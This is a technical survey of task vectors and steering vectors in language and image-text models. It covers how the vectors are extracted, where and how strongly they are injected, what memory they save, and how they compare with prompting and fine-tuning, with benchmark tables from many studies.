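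Minimising d directly would require gradient descent, so they minimise a simpler quantity. Let h₀(x) be the query's hidden state after the last layer without demonstrations, and h_D(x) the same state with them. Adding the difference h_D(x) − h₀(x) would reproduce the model's answer exactly, but calculating it for a new query would mean processing the demonstrations again. Kwon and colleagues therefore predict it from h₀(x) by multiplying with a matrix W. They run N = 256 unlabelled queries both with and without the demonstrations, put the states h₀ into the columns of a matrix H and the differences into the columns of Y, and choose the W that minimises

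‖Y − WH‖² + λ‖W‖².

The second term keeps the entries of W small, so that the matrix does not fit noise. The solution is a formula that a computer evaluates once:

W = YHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Kwon and colleagues prove that d is at most a constant times the square root of the average squared error in the hidden states, so a small error guarantees similar answers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hidden state has one entry. Two queries have h₀ = 1 and h₀ = 2, and the demonstrations shift them by 0.5 and 1.1. With λ = 1, W is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.1) / (1² + 2² + 1) = 0.45. For a new query with h₀ = 3, the predicted shift is 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the model computes its answer from 3 + 1.35 = 4.35.

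The shift is therefore different for every query, and the method stores a matrix instead of a vector. For a model with 4,096 entries per hidden state, the matrix has almost 17 million. When Kwon and colleagues used the average difference as one fixed vector for all queries, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was 55.7%, compared with 75.2% with the matrix and 63.5% without any vector. The fixed vector probably did worse because it was injected after the last layer, where no further computation can combine it with the query, so it changes each answer's score by the same amount for every query. Hendel's fixed vectors, which are injected at an earlier layer, scored 70.8% in the same model.

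Kwon and colleagues tested the linear task vector on eight classification benchmarks with 30 demonstrations. The average accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | No examples | Best older vector | Linear task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
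| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |

The linear task vector outperformed the other vectors in all five models. Kwon and colleagues report an improvement of 9.2%, but that is the largest of the five gains, for Llama 2 13B. The smallest gain is 2.9 percentage points and the mean is about 5.7.

Part of the linear task vector's lead comes from how the other methods were set up. I2CL adds vectors at every layer and normally tunes their strengths on labelled data. Kwon and colleagues left out this tuning in the main comparison to compare only methods without training. With its usual tuning, I2CL beat the linear task vector in both Llama 2 models, by 6.1 points in the smaller one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the linear task vector's lead over the best older method shrank from 4.7 points to 2.9 when all methods could use the same 256 queries.

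The linear task vector helped less on longer outputs. On English-to-French translation, it raised the score from 28.4 to 30.5, while demonstrations raised the score to 35.7. On school mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy from 22.3% to 20.4%. A variant that fits and applies the matrix at every generated token reached 28.6%, far below the 49.7% with demonstrations.

A method that imitates a model's answers also copies its errors. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated this by transferring task information from a model with 72 billion parameters to one with 7 billion. On average, the smaller model did as well with the transferred information as the larger one did with its own linear task vector. The exception was TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer expected. The larger model did worse on TREC than the smaller one with demonstrations (75.4% against 87.0%), and the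 transfer lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%.

### Other ways to choose heads

Choosing better heads can also improve function vectors. Causal mediation is slow because it needs a separate run for every head on every shuffled prompt. Layer-wise relevance propagation is faster. It works backwards through the network from the score of the model's answer, dividing that score among the components that contributed to it, so one pass gives every head a share. For function vectors made from instructions, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* that selecting heads this way substantially improves efficiency and accuracy. They also got higher accuracy by spreading the injection out than by adding one combined vector.

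Mean-field deviation requires no backward pass and no shuffled prompts. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella first estimate from a large body of ordinary text what each head would be expected to output at a given token, such as the colon before an answer. They then average the head's actual output at that token over the task's prompts and subtract the expected output:

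r(h) = mean output of head h on task prompts − expected output of head h.

They select the ten heads with the longest r(h). They can then sum either the raw outputs, as Todd and colleagues do, or the deviations r(h).

They compared all four combinations in Gemma 2 2B, with 20 word pairs for extraction and 40 for testing, and repeated this with three different splits. The table gives the share of correct answers without demonstrations.

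| Task | Causal heads, raw outputs | Causal heads, deviations | Mean-field heads, raw outputs | Mean-field heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

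The two methods had only two or three of their ten heads in common, and neither was better overall. The mean-field heads did well on the past tense and translation but failed completely on capitals and currencies. A head can evidently behave very differently from usual without contributing much to the answer. In GPT-J, the two selections shared four to seven heads and worked about equally well.

The second column may show the more useful result. With the causally selected heads, subtracting the expected output never lowered accuracy and often raised it a great deal, with the mean over the six tasks rising from 0.38 to 0.58. With mean-field heads, subtraction left accuracy the same or slightly lower. If the first pattern holds in other models, subtraction would be an easy way to improve the standard function vector, but so far the evidence comes from six tasks in one small model.

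### Instructions, contrasts and single examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of demonstrations. Causal mediation needs uninformative prompts for comparison, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. So they replaced the instruction with a random sequence of tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task, each about as probable under the model as the original.

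On about 50 tasks, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked much better in models further trained to follow instructions. Demonstrations and instructions shared seven of their 20 strongest heads in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models, so the two ways of describing a task seem to rely on partly different mechanisms. Injecting both vectors usually worked better than injecting one. But in some cases, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention rather than extra information.

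Using instructions still requires labelled data. Davidson and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over 100 labelled queries, keeping only the queries the model answered correctly, and used 25 more to measure the heads' effects. They also had a much larger model write the instructions from demonstrations, though a person could write them instead.

The simplest alternative to selecting heads is a contrastive vector. For a task, at layer ℓ, it can be

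v = mean of h(ℓ) on prompts with demonstrations − mean of h(ℓ) on prompts without them.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) applies the formula to 15 prompts of each kind, at the last token. Subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, so the remainder should mostly be the effect of the demonstrations. The fixed vector that failed after the last layer in Kwon and colleagues' test comes from essentially the same formula, so a good vector still needs a suitable layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tries many layers, with scales from 0.5 to 5, and reports the best accuracy over all of them. Someone who has to choose the layer and scale in advance should expect lower accuracy.

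Gradient descent can also work from very little data. Yang and colleagues cite as a precedent Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who optimise a steering vector on a single example and use it to influence safety-relevant behaviour. A single example is riskier for a task with many different answers. A vector trained only on "Corn → Yellow" could reach a very low loss by making "Yellow" probable after any word. This is less of a risk for a behaviour such as refusing a request, because the desired reply begins in much the same way for most inputs.

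### What each method needs

| Method | Data used in the experiments | Gradient descent | What one stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, causal heads | Prompts with demonstrations, shuffled prompts, labelled queries | No | One vector |
| Function vector, mean-field heads | Prompts with demonstrations, ordinary text | No | One vector |
| Function vector from instructions | Instructions, 125 labelled queries | No | One vector |
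| Contrastive vector | 15 inputs with demonstrations, 15 without | No | One vector |
| Linear task vector | Up to 30 labelled demonstrations, 256 unlabelled queries | No | One matrix |
| Learned task vector | 400 labelled examples for antonyms | Yes | One vector per place of injection |
| Single-example vector | One example | Yes | One vector |

Several methods also need labelled examples to choose the layer or the scale, so a method that requires no training may still require labels. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, Hendel's task vector and the function vector each had 32 labelled examples for this.

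The main obstacle to training is memory, because gradient descent must store the model's intermediate results to work backwards through them. For Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2, Yang and colleagues measured peak memory use of 43.6 gigabytes during training and 16.4 when using the finished vector. A graphics card that can run the model may therefore have too little memory to train a vector for it. Time is less of an obstacle. On the same benchmark, a learned task vector for Llama 2 7B took less time to produce and test than I2CL or another recorded method, both of which also involve elaborate optimisation.

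With a few labelled examples, a recorded vector or the linear task vector is the natural choice. With hundreds, a trained vector is likely to be more accurate, but ordinary fine-tuning is then an alternative, as well as demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues compared their linear task vector with LoRA, which they trained to reproduce the same hidden states. The linear task vector was faster and more accurate with ten demonstrations. With 30 or 50, LoRA was more accurate but took about three times as long.

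## Where is the vector inserted, how strongly, and what does it save?

Using a task vector requires choosing a layer, a token and a strength for the injection. A good vector may do nothing if it is injected at the wrong layer or token, and injecting it too strongly spoils the model's output.

### Replacement, addition and single heads

If h is the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, v the stored vector and α the scale, replacement is h := v and addition is h := h + αv. One can also intervene on separate attention heads. If a(i) is the output of head i at the chosen token and ā(i) is its stored average for the task, the operation is

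a(i) := ā(i) for every selected head i.

Each layer then adds the stored outputs of its selected heads to the residual stream, along with the computed outputs of its other heads and its perceptron.

A recorded hidden state can replace h without scaling because it is complete and already has a size that later layers can handle. A function vector contains only the output of a few attention heads. Replacing h with it would erase everything else in the residual stream at that token, so Todd and colleagues add it to h instead.

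### Which layer and which token?

The best layer is usually between a third and halfway through the model. Brumley and colleagues used layer 11 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) also reports the highest accuracy at intermediate layers, around layer 19, in a model that takes images as well as text.

These are only starting points, because the best layer varies between tasks. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for the best layer separately for each task. In the smaller Gemma 3 models, they tried every third layer, measured accuracy on 50 queries, and used the best layer for the remaining queries. A search like this takes little compute, since testing ten layers at five scales on 50 queries requires only 2,500 short runs.

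Researchers usually insert the vector at the last token before the answer, such as the arrow in "Corn →", because the model computes the first word of its answer there. Yang and colleagues found that a vector trained for another position can work there, but recorded vectors rarely work outside the usual position. Researchers often insert steering vectors for style or topic at every token, including those the model generates, so that they affect the whole reply.

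### Choosing the scale

A scale that works in one model can be useless in another because hidden states differ in length between models. Each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before its attention heads or perceptron use it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the hidden state.

Suppose h has length 10, v has length 5, and they are at right angles. With α = 1, their sum has length √(100 + 25) ≈ 11.2, and v's length is 5 / 11.2, or about 45%, of that. If h has length 200 in another model, the same v is only 2.5% of the sum's length, and α would have to be 20 to get back to 45%. This also happens within a single model, since the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it. A scale chosen for layer 10 may be too small for layer 25.

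This may explain why Li and colleagues could not make function vectors work in Gemma 3. They suspect that the model's rescaling and growing residual stream require a larger scale at later layers, but they did not test this. Setting the length of αv as a fraction of the length of h removes the difference in size, but two models can still respond differently to the same fraction, so a new model needs a new search.

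Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) set the scale in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, by measuring how far ordinary hidden states reach along the vector's direction and taking the largest value as the unit. For each concept, they tried 14 multiples of this unit, selected the best one on half of the test instructions, and reported results on the other half.

Larger multiples of the vector always made the replies less relevant to the instruction. As the scale increased, the intended concept became more noticeable and then less so at the earlier layers, while at the later layers it mostly kept getting stronger. The best scale is therefore a compromise that depends on the layer. Changing the scale can also change which behaviour the vector produces. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four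 different scales.

### One summed vector or separate heads

A function vector puts the outputs of heads from different layers into a single layer, so some of the information arrives earlier than in an ordinary run with demonstrations, and some arrives later. Pham and colleagues compared this with a distributed function vector, which returns each head's average output to the head it came from and also removes the need to search for an injection layer.

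In tests on more than 40 short tasks, the distributed version had higher average accuracy than the summed version in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with gains of up to 15.6 percentage points, even though a search had picked the best layer for the summed version. The tests used vectors made from written instructions and the 20 strongest heads.

Todd and colleagues had seen little difference on most tasks when they tried something similar in GPT-J. They used an older model and gave it demonstrations instead of instructions, and it isn't clear from the two studies which of these differences matters. Pham and colleagues suggest that information about a task is spread over many places in the model and that a single injection captures it less accurately.

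Their example of translation into Spanish shows the limits of the improvement. Given the prompt "I love Yellowstone National Park" and the standard function vector, Llama 3.2 3B continued in English. With separate injection and heads selected by relevance propagation, it replied "Me too!" and then asked questions in Spanish, but it did not translate the sentence.

Accuracy on single words can also understate how well a vector works. The combined method failed on 41 antonym queries, but 17 of its wrong answers were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil". Another 9 were the beginnings of words, such as "un-", that could have become correct answers.

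The method used to choose the heads also affects how long it takes to make the vector. On one graphics card, causal mediation processed 1.63 samples a minute for Llama 3.1 8B, and relevance propagation processed 1,308. At these rates, 1,000 samples take about ten hours with the first method and less than a minute with the second.

### Answers with several steps

Most tests so far use one-word answers. Li and colleagues examined what happens before and after that word. They used 30 tasks, of which 14 had short answers, 10 applied one rule to several words, and 6 combined different rules. The main experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and a replication used three Qwen3 models.

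Every example in a prompt was formatted like "Q: true", a line break, and "A: false", so five tokens were the same in all examples: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A", and its colon. For each of these tokens, the researchers recorded the hidden state in a prompt with demonstrations and used it to replace the hidden state at the corresponding token in a prompt without demonstrations. They call a task representation transferable if this replacement makes the model perform the task.

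In Gemma 3, the hidden state at the colon after "A" was transferable for most of the short tasks. Hidden states at the other four tokens gave almost zero accuracy on most tasks when transferred, regardless of how many demonstrations the prompt contained. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from the hidden state at any of the five tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks could explain some of the classifier's accuracy, but it stayed high on nine list tasks that used the same kinds of words.

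A hidden state can therefore contain information about the task without being able to make the model perform it. The model seems to build a usable representation of the task just before using it, which is why the paper calls these representations "just-in-time". The separation is not complete, though, because hidden states from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks when Li and colleagues inserted them at the colon after "A".

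A vector injected once, at the colon, sometimes supported an answer of several words when every word required the same task, but accuracy often fell from one word to the next. For example, the query "fall, everybody, intact" calls for three antonyms, "rise, nobody, broken". When each word required a different task, the effect usually ended after the first word. The query "upper, Greece, artists" calls for an antonym, a capital and a French translation, "lower, Athens, artistes", but the vector specified only the antonym.

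One injection can still influence later words in two ways. Heads in later layers can attend to the changed state at the colon, and the first answer becomes part of the text and can serve as an example for the second. An antonym is a useful example if the next answer should also be an antonym, but not if it should be a capital. This would explain why mixed tasks fail so abruptly, although Li and colleagues did not test it.

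They tested whether a second injection helps. While the model was generating its answer to a mixed task, they replaced the hidden state at a comma with one recorded at the same comma in a prompt with demonstrations. The next part of the answer was correct 20 to 46% of the time, depending on the model. When they used a hidden state recorded at the colon instead, the figure was below 0.5%. The hidden state from the comma did almost nothing for later parts of the answer, which were correct at most 1.6% of the time.

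A system that performs several different steps would therefore need a vector for each one, injected where that step begins. Software can easily find the commas in a list, but it is much harder to predict the token at which a model will finish summarising a customer's complaint and begin drafting a reply. Repeated injection was also less accurate than injection for a single task. Li and colleagues suggest that the information for a later step is divided between the colon and the comma. If so, no single recorded vector would contain all of it.

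### Writing a steering vector into the weights

Injection normally requires code that changes activations while the model runs. If someone wants to add αv at every token for every query, they can instead add it once to a layer's bias, a vector that the layer adds to its output regardless of the input:

b(new) = b(old) + αv.

The results are identical, but this is unsuitable for a task vector that should act only at the last token or only for some queries.

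A more flexible version became widely known in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improve the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics by editing its weights without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how the edit works. Qwen often got stuck repeating the same lines, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It subtracted the mean hidden state of the productive texts from that of the looping ones and scaled the difference to length 1 to get u, a contrastive vector for looping.

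Astra then edited the perceptrons of two layers. A perceptron's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …,

where the vectors w are columns of a weight matrix and the numbers m depend on the current token. The dot product u · w measures how far a column points in the looping direction. Astra changed selected columns by the rule

w(new) = w − α(u · w)u.

With α = 1, the column no longer contributes to looping. With α = 6, its contribution is reversed and becomes five times as large, so a column that used to add 1 in the direction u now adds −5. If we sum the changes over all edited columns, the layer's output at each token changes by

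−α[m₁(u · w₁) + m₂(u · w₂) + …]u.

This is a fixed direction multiplied by a number, as in ordinary steering, but the number depends on the current token. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the edit as a special case of context-dependent activation steering. Perceptrons are suited to this because each neuron already adds a fixed vector whose strength depends on the context, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

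The direction and the scale both mattered. On training problems, Qwen's accuracy was about 9% before the edit and 12.5% after a similar edit with a random direction. When Astra edited every column in the two layers, accuracy was 33% with α = 1 and 48% with α = 3. The final version, with α = 6 on only 64 columns per layer, reached 55%. Astra's search had taken about eight hours. Barry later replaced it with a method that took minutes, which optimised small changes to push looping tokens away from u while barely moving productive ones. Editing eight columns per layer this way matched Astra's result, scoring 51.7% on MATH-500 against 50.9% for the original edit in the same test.

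Takehi and colleagues present their work as evidence that language models can read and write weights directly. Wang and colleagues reply that Astra acted more like a clever researcher who combined a known steering method with synthetic data. The algebra supports Wang and colleagues on this edit, but it doesn't apply to other results in the original work, such as the small game-playing networks that Astra wrote from scratch.

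The edit removed a fault that had kept Qwen from using abilities it already had, rather than teaching it a new task. Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also rose from 21% to 62%. Astra brought little improvement in Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

### What a vector saves

The memory saving is easy to calculate for Llama 3.1 8B. As the model reads a prompt, it stores a key and a value for every token. These are vectors that later tokens' attention heads use to decide how much to copy from that token and what to copy. The model has 32 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every key and value contains 128 numbers. At 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes, so one token occupies

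32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

Eight examples of 60 tokens make 480 tokens, which occupy about 63 MB. One task vector has 4,096 numbers and takes 8 KB, or 1/7,680 as much. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of some alternatives:

| How one specifies the task | Memory |
|---|---|
| 1,000 examples of 60 tokens | 7.9 GB |
| Eight examples of 60 tokens | 63 MB |
| Kwon and colleagues' matrix | 34 MB |
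| Written instruction of 15 tokens | 2 MB |
| One vector | 8 KB |
| 20 separate head outputs of 128 numbers | 5 KB |

The matrix for the linear task vector needs more than half as much memory as the eight examples. A written instruction needs very little memory, so a vector saves the most on tasks that are hard to describe and need many examples.

The eight examples lengthen the prompt for a 20-token query to 500 tokens. Without them, the model does about 96% less work before it begins to answer. Prompt caching removes most of this difference, because the operator keeps the examples' keys and values after the first request and reuses them for every later request that begins with the same text.

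With caching, the only extra work left is computing each new token's attention to the 480 stored tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this takes roughly 0.25 billion arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the rest of the model, so the vector saves less than 2% of the computation. The vector still saves memory, which is important when one machine has to switch between many tasks. A thousand cached sets of eight examples would take 63 GB, while a thousand vectors would take 8 MB.

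### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

These savings matter little if the vector works much worse than a prompt. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow an unrelated instruction and include the concept in its reply. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt describing the concept. The trained methods had up to 144 examples per concept.

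A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Steering methods that act at one layer did best at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, with these average scores:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
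| Prompting | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Steering vector trained on answers | 0.07 | 0.02 |

LoReFT trains a small correction to the hidden states. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, although it leaves the original weights unchanged. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. In the smaller model, it performed nearly as well as prompting. In the larger model, prompting improved a great deal while the steering methods hardly improved, perhaps because larger models are better at following written requests.

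The last row is surprising because that method resembles the learned task vector that did so well in Yang and colleagues' tests. But their vector mostly had to determine a short answer with a known correct form, while *AXBENCH* requires a vector to bring up a topic throughout a long reply without disturbing anything else.

Results from 2026, including Zhu and Zhu's, have not overturned the advantage of prompting. Shone and Dunlap report that the output vectors of single neurons steer about as well as trained methods. This makes steering vectors easier to obtain but doesn't show that they work better than a prompt.

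On tasks with right answers, demonstrations beat the recorded vectors in Woo and colleagues' tests. Only Yang and colleagues' learned vectors could match eight demonstrations on such tasks, and they were trained on far more labelled data. An operator with that much data could also put many more than eight examples in the prompt and cache them.

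## Does this work for images and image-text models?

Examples take up far more room when they contain pictures. An image-text model takes in pictures and text, answers in text, and turns each picture into tokens before its language layers process it. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) tested four such models in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*. In these models, each picture takes 64 to 256 tokens and a prompt can have at most 8,192, so a prompt can hold at most about 30 to 130 pictures.

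Long prompts are also slow. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured this for Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model. It began its answer after 0.1 seconds with the query alone and after 5.9 seconds with 32 examples, while peak memory rose from 16.5 to 68.7 GiB. The model processed the examples again for every query. Prompt caching would avoid most of the delay, but it doesn't let more pictures fit into the prompt.

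### A model that completes images

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for task vectors in MAE-VQGAN, a model that fills in missing parts of images. A user gives it a task using a two-by-two grid. The top row contains an example input and its output, such as a photograph of a dog and a black-and-white mask of the dog's shape. The query goes at the bottom left, and the model fills in the bottom right.

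In a language model, the obvious place to look for a task vector is the last token before the answer. MAE-VQGAN doesn't process its tokens in sequence, so information about the task could be at any of them. Its 24 encoder layers process the visible parts of the grid, and its 8 decoder layers produce the missing part. Each layer has 16 attention heads.

Hojel and colleagues first gave each head and token a score:

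score = variance of the activation between tasks / average variance within a task.

A high score means that the activation depends more on the task than on the picture. The two best heads scored 2.17 and 1.08, and the worst about 0.02. But a head can also score highly for a superficial reason, such as one task having black-and-white outputs when the others have coloured ones. When the researchers simply replaced the highest-scoring activations with their averages for the task, the model did much worse than when it was given an example. Li and colleagues later found a similar result for text in Gemma 3, where the task could be identified from hidden states that often could not make the model perform it.

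The method that worked was a search by trial and error with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. Each candidate position has a probability of being selected, initially about 27%. The search draws random sets of positions, replaces the activations there with their task averages, and measures the error on images with known answers. It then raises the probability of selections that went with low error and lowers the others. In symbols, if z is a set of positions and p(z) the probability of drawing it, the search follows an estimate of

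gradient of the expected error = average over sampled sets of [error(z) · gradient of log p(z)].

This search requires only the error of each run, so it doesn't need backpropagation. To limit the number of choices, Hojel and colleagues usually grouped all the tokens in each quarter of the grid, which left 1,152 yes-or-no decisions. They used 320 runs per step for 600 steps, or 192,000 in total. That is about as many as Todd and colleagues needed for causal mediation in GPT-J, but this search tests heads in combination.

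The next table compares the results with the model's results when it receives one example. Segmentation means marking the main object, and its score is the overlap with the correct mask, so higher is better. The other scores are errors.

| Task | One example | REINFORCE vectors | Vectors chosen by causal mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (overlap) | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.230 |
| Brightening a dark image (error) | 0.685 | 0.458 | 0.825 |
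| Colouring a grey image (error) | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.895 |
| Filling a hole (error) | 0.550 | 0.480 | 1.750 |

The vectors beat the example on every task, though they did not improve segmentation in two of the dataset's four parts. They also used much more data, since Hojel and colleagues averaged activations over 100 prompts and used ten images with known answers for the search, while the model in the first column had a single example. The search also works for text. In Llama 2 7B, it raised accuracy on naming capitals to 95.2%, compared with 82.5% for causal mediation and 95.1% for ten demonstrations.

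Hojel and colleagues conclude that task information in this model is spread over both the encoder and the decoder. On segmentation, replacing activations only in the encoder gave an average overlap of 0.13, and replacing them only in the decoder gave 0.31. The paper reports two sets of figures for replacing both, which average 0.33 and 0.35. The decoder is clearly more important, and the evidence that the encoder contributes anything is the gain of 0.02 to 0.04 over replacing activations in the decoder alone.

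### Averaging hundreds of examples

Huang and colleagues adapted this search to image-text models. They call the result a multimodal task vector, although it is a set of separate head outputs. They first run 100 prompts, each with four different examples and a query, and average every head's output at the last token. The averages draw on 400 examples, many more than some of the models could process at once.

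The second step uses REINFORCE to select the heads. It tries random sets of heads on another 100 labelled examples, replaces the heads' outputs with the averages, and favours sets that make the correct answer more probable. These examples have the same format as the intended queries, so if users will send a picture and a question with no examples, the search uses prompts of that form. Hojel's group had used the same kind of data for recording and searching, whereas Huang and colleagues consider it important to separate the two steps. For a new query, the model runs normally except that the selected heads output their stored averages.

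They tested the method on VizWiz, which consists of photographs taken by blind people with questions about them, and OK-VQA, where the answers require knowledge from outside the picture. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | VizWiz: no examples | VizWiz: 8 examples | VizWiz: task vector | OK-VQA: no examples | OK-VQA: 8 examples | OK-VQA: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 35.2 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
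| Idefics2 8B | 31.3 | 43.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| VILA 1.5 8B | 28.0 | 44.2 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| MANTIS 8B | 36.3 | 27.5 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The vector did best everywhere, but on OK-VQA only VILA gained much. Examples in the prompt made MANTIS worse at VizWiz, yet a vector recorded from such prompts helped it a great deal. This is probably because the search can leave out heads whose outputs hurt performance. If so, the 100 labelled examples used for the search are an important part of the method.

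Two further tests gave the model one photograph of each of two flower or bird species and asked it to identify which species a third photograph showed. Qwen-VL scored 55.0% on flowers and 56.5% on birds, little better than guessing, and the task vector raised this to 78.1% and 80.0%. None of the tested species had appeared in the examples used to make the vector, so it must have conveyed how to do the comparison rather than what particular species look like. Idefics2 and VILA scored above 80% without the vector and gained only one or two points from it.

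More examples improved the vector, up to a point. On VizWiz with Qwen-VL, Huang and colleagues got the highest accuracy from 1,000 examples. They also found that some tasks may not need their own search for attention heads. VILA scored 38.3% on OK-VQA with heads selected on VizWiz, compared with 40.6% with heads selected on OK-VQA.

Fine-tuning Qwen-VL on the same number of examples gave 62.0% on VizWiz, compared with 45.6% for the vector, but it lowered accuracy on OK-VQA from 58.6% to 25.1%. A vector avoids this problem because the operator can leave it out for other tasks.

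### Faster selection of heads

REINFORCE can select different heads each time it runs, and some of them have little effect on the answer. Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, therefore replaced the search for heads with a measurement. Their method is called STV, for sensitivity-aware task vector. For each head, it calculates how far the output moves when examples are added to the prompt:

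sensitivity(h) = mean over queries of ‖output of h with examples − output of h without‖.

STV keeps the 64 most sensitive heads. Finding them took 88 seconds for Qwen-VL on VizWiz, while Huang's search took 6,000 seconds. Sensitivity doesn't prove that a head is useful, and selecting heads by unusual activity had failed completely on some text tasks in Gemma 2. But STV selected much the same heads with 100 samples as with 500, and using them raised accuracy on VizWiz from 35.2% to 49.2%.

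Ma and colleagues also suspected that averaging loses information. If a head outputs (1, 0) on half the prompts and (−1, 0) on the rest, the average is (0, 0), which resembles neither output. STV therefore sorts each head's recorded outputs into 16 clusters and uses REINFORCE to choose one cluster's centre for each head. The next table gives Qwen-VL's accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | No examples | 4 examples | Huang's task vector | STV |
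|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 35.2 | 42.0 | 45.6 | 58.3 |
| OK-VQA | 57.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Textures | 55.1 | 55.5 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Flowers | 55.2 | 54.7 | 78.1 | 81.5 |
| Birds | 56.5 | 56.2 | 80.0 | 82.3 |

STV is ahead on all five datasets, by one to four points on most and by almost 13 on VizWiz. The VizWiz lead is doubtful, because Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, later got 54.6% from Huang's method with the same model, though with a different set-up. STV does have a clear advantage over long prompts. Qwen-VL reached 49.8% with 32 examples in the prompt and ran out of memory with 64.

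The older text methods did badly in this comparison. Ma and colleagues report that Idefics2's accuracy on flowers fell from 82.8% to 51.0% with Hendel's task vector and to 54.4% with the function vector. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Hendel's vector left Idefics2 close to its accuracy without examples, so the settings Ma and colleagues used may have caused the drop.

### Relations between objects

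*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* applies Todd and colleagues' method to a task that people find easy. The model is given a picture of several objects and the name of one of them, and it has to name the object that is, say, above it. As with "Corn →", the prompt doesn't indicate which relation is meant. Unlike Todd and colleagues, the researchers selected a separate set of ten heads for each relation.

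Recorded vectors helped only modestly. On artificial pictures with objects absent from the extraction data, Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 21.3% with four examples in the prompt and 23.3% with the function vector. The researchers then froze the model's weights and trained the vector further by gradient descent on 1,000 labelled pictures, which raised accuracy to 72.2%. Since this training changed only one vector for each relation, Qwen3-VL must already have had most of the ability to locate the right object, but neither the examples nor the recorded vector had made the model use it. The same procedure raised the accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an older model, only from 11% to 13.6%.

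The vectors can also be combined for relations that had no vector of their own, such as "above and to the right". This requires one solved example, in which object x has the answer y. The model answers the example once with each of the four basic vectors, for above, below, left and right, and each vector v(t) gets a weight proportional to the probability it gives to the correct answer:

w(t) = P(y | x, v(t)) / sum of these probabilities over the four vectors.

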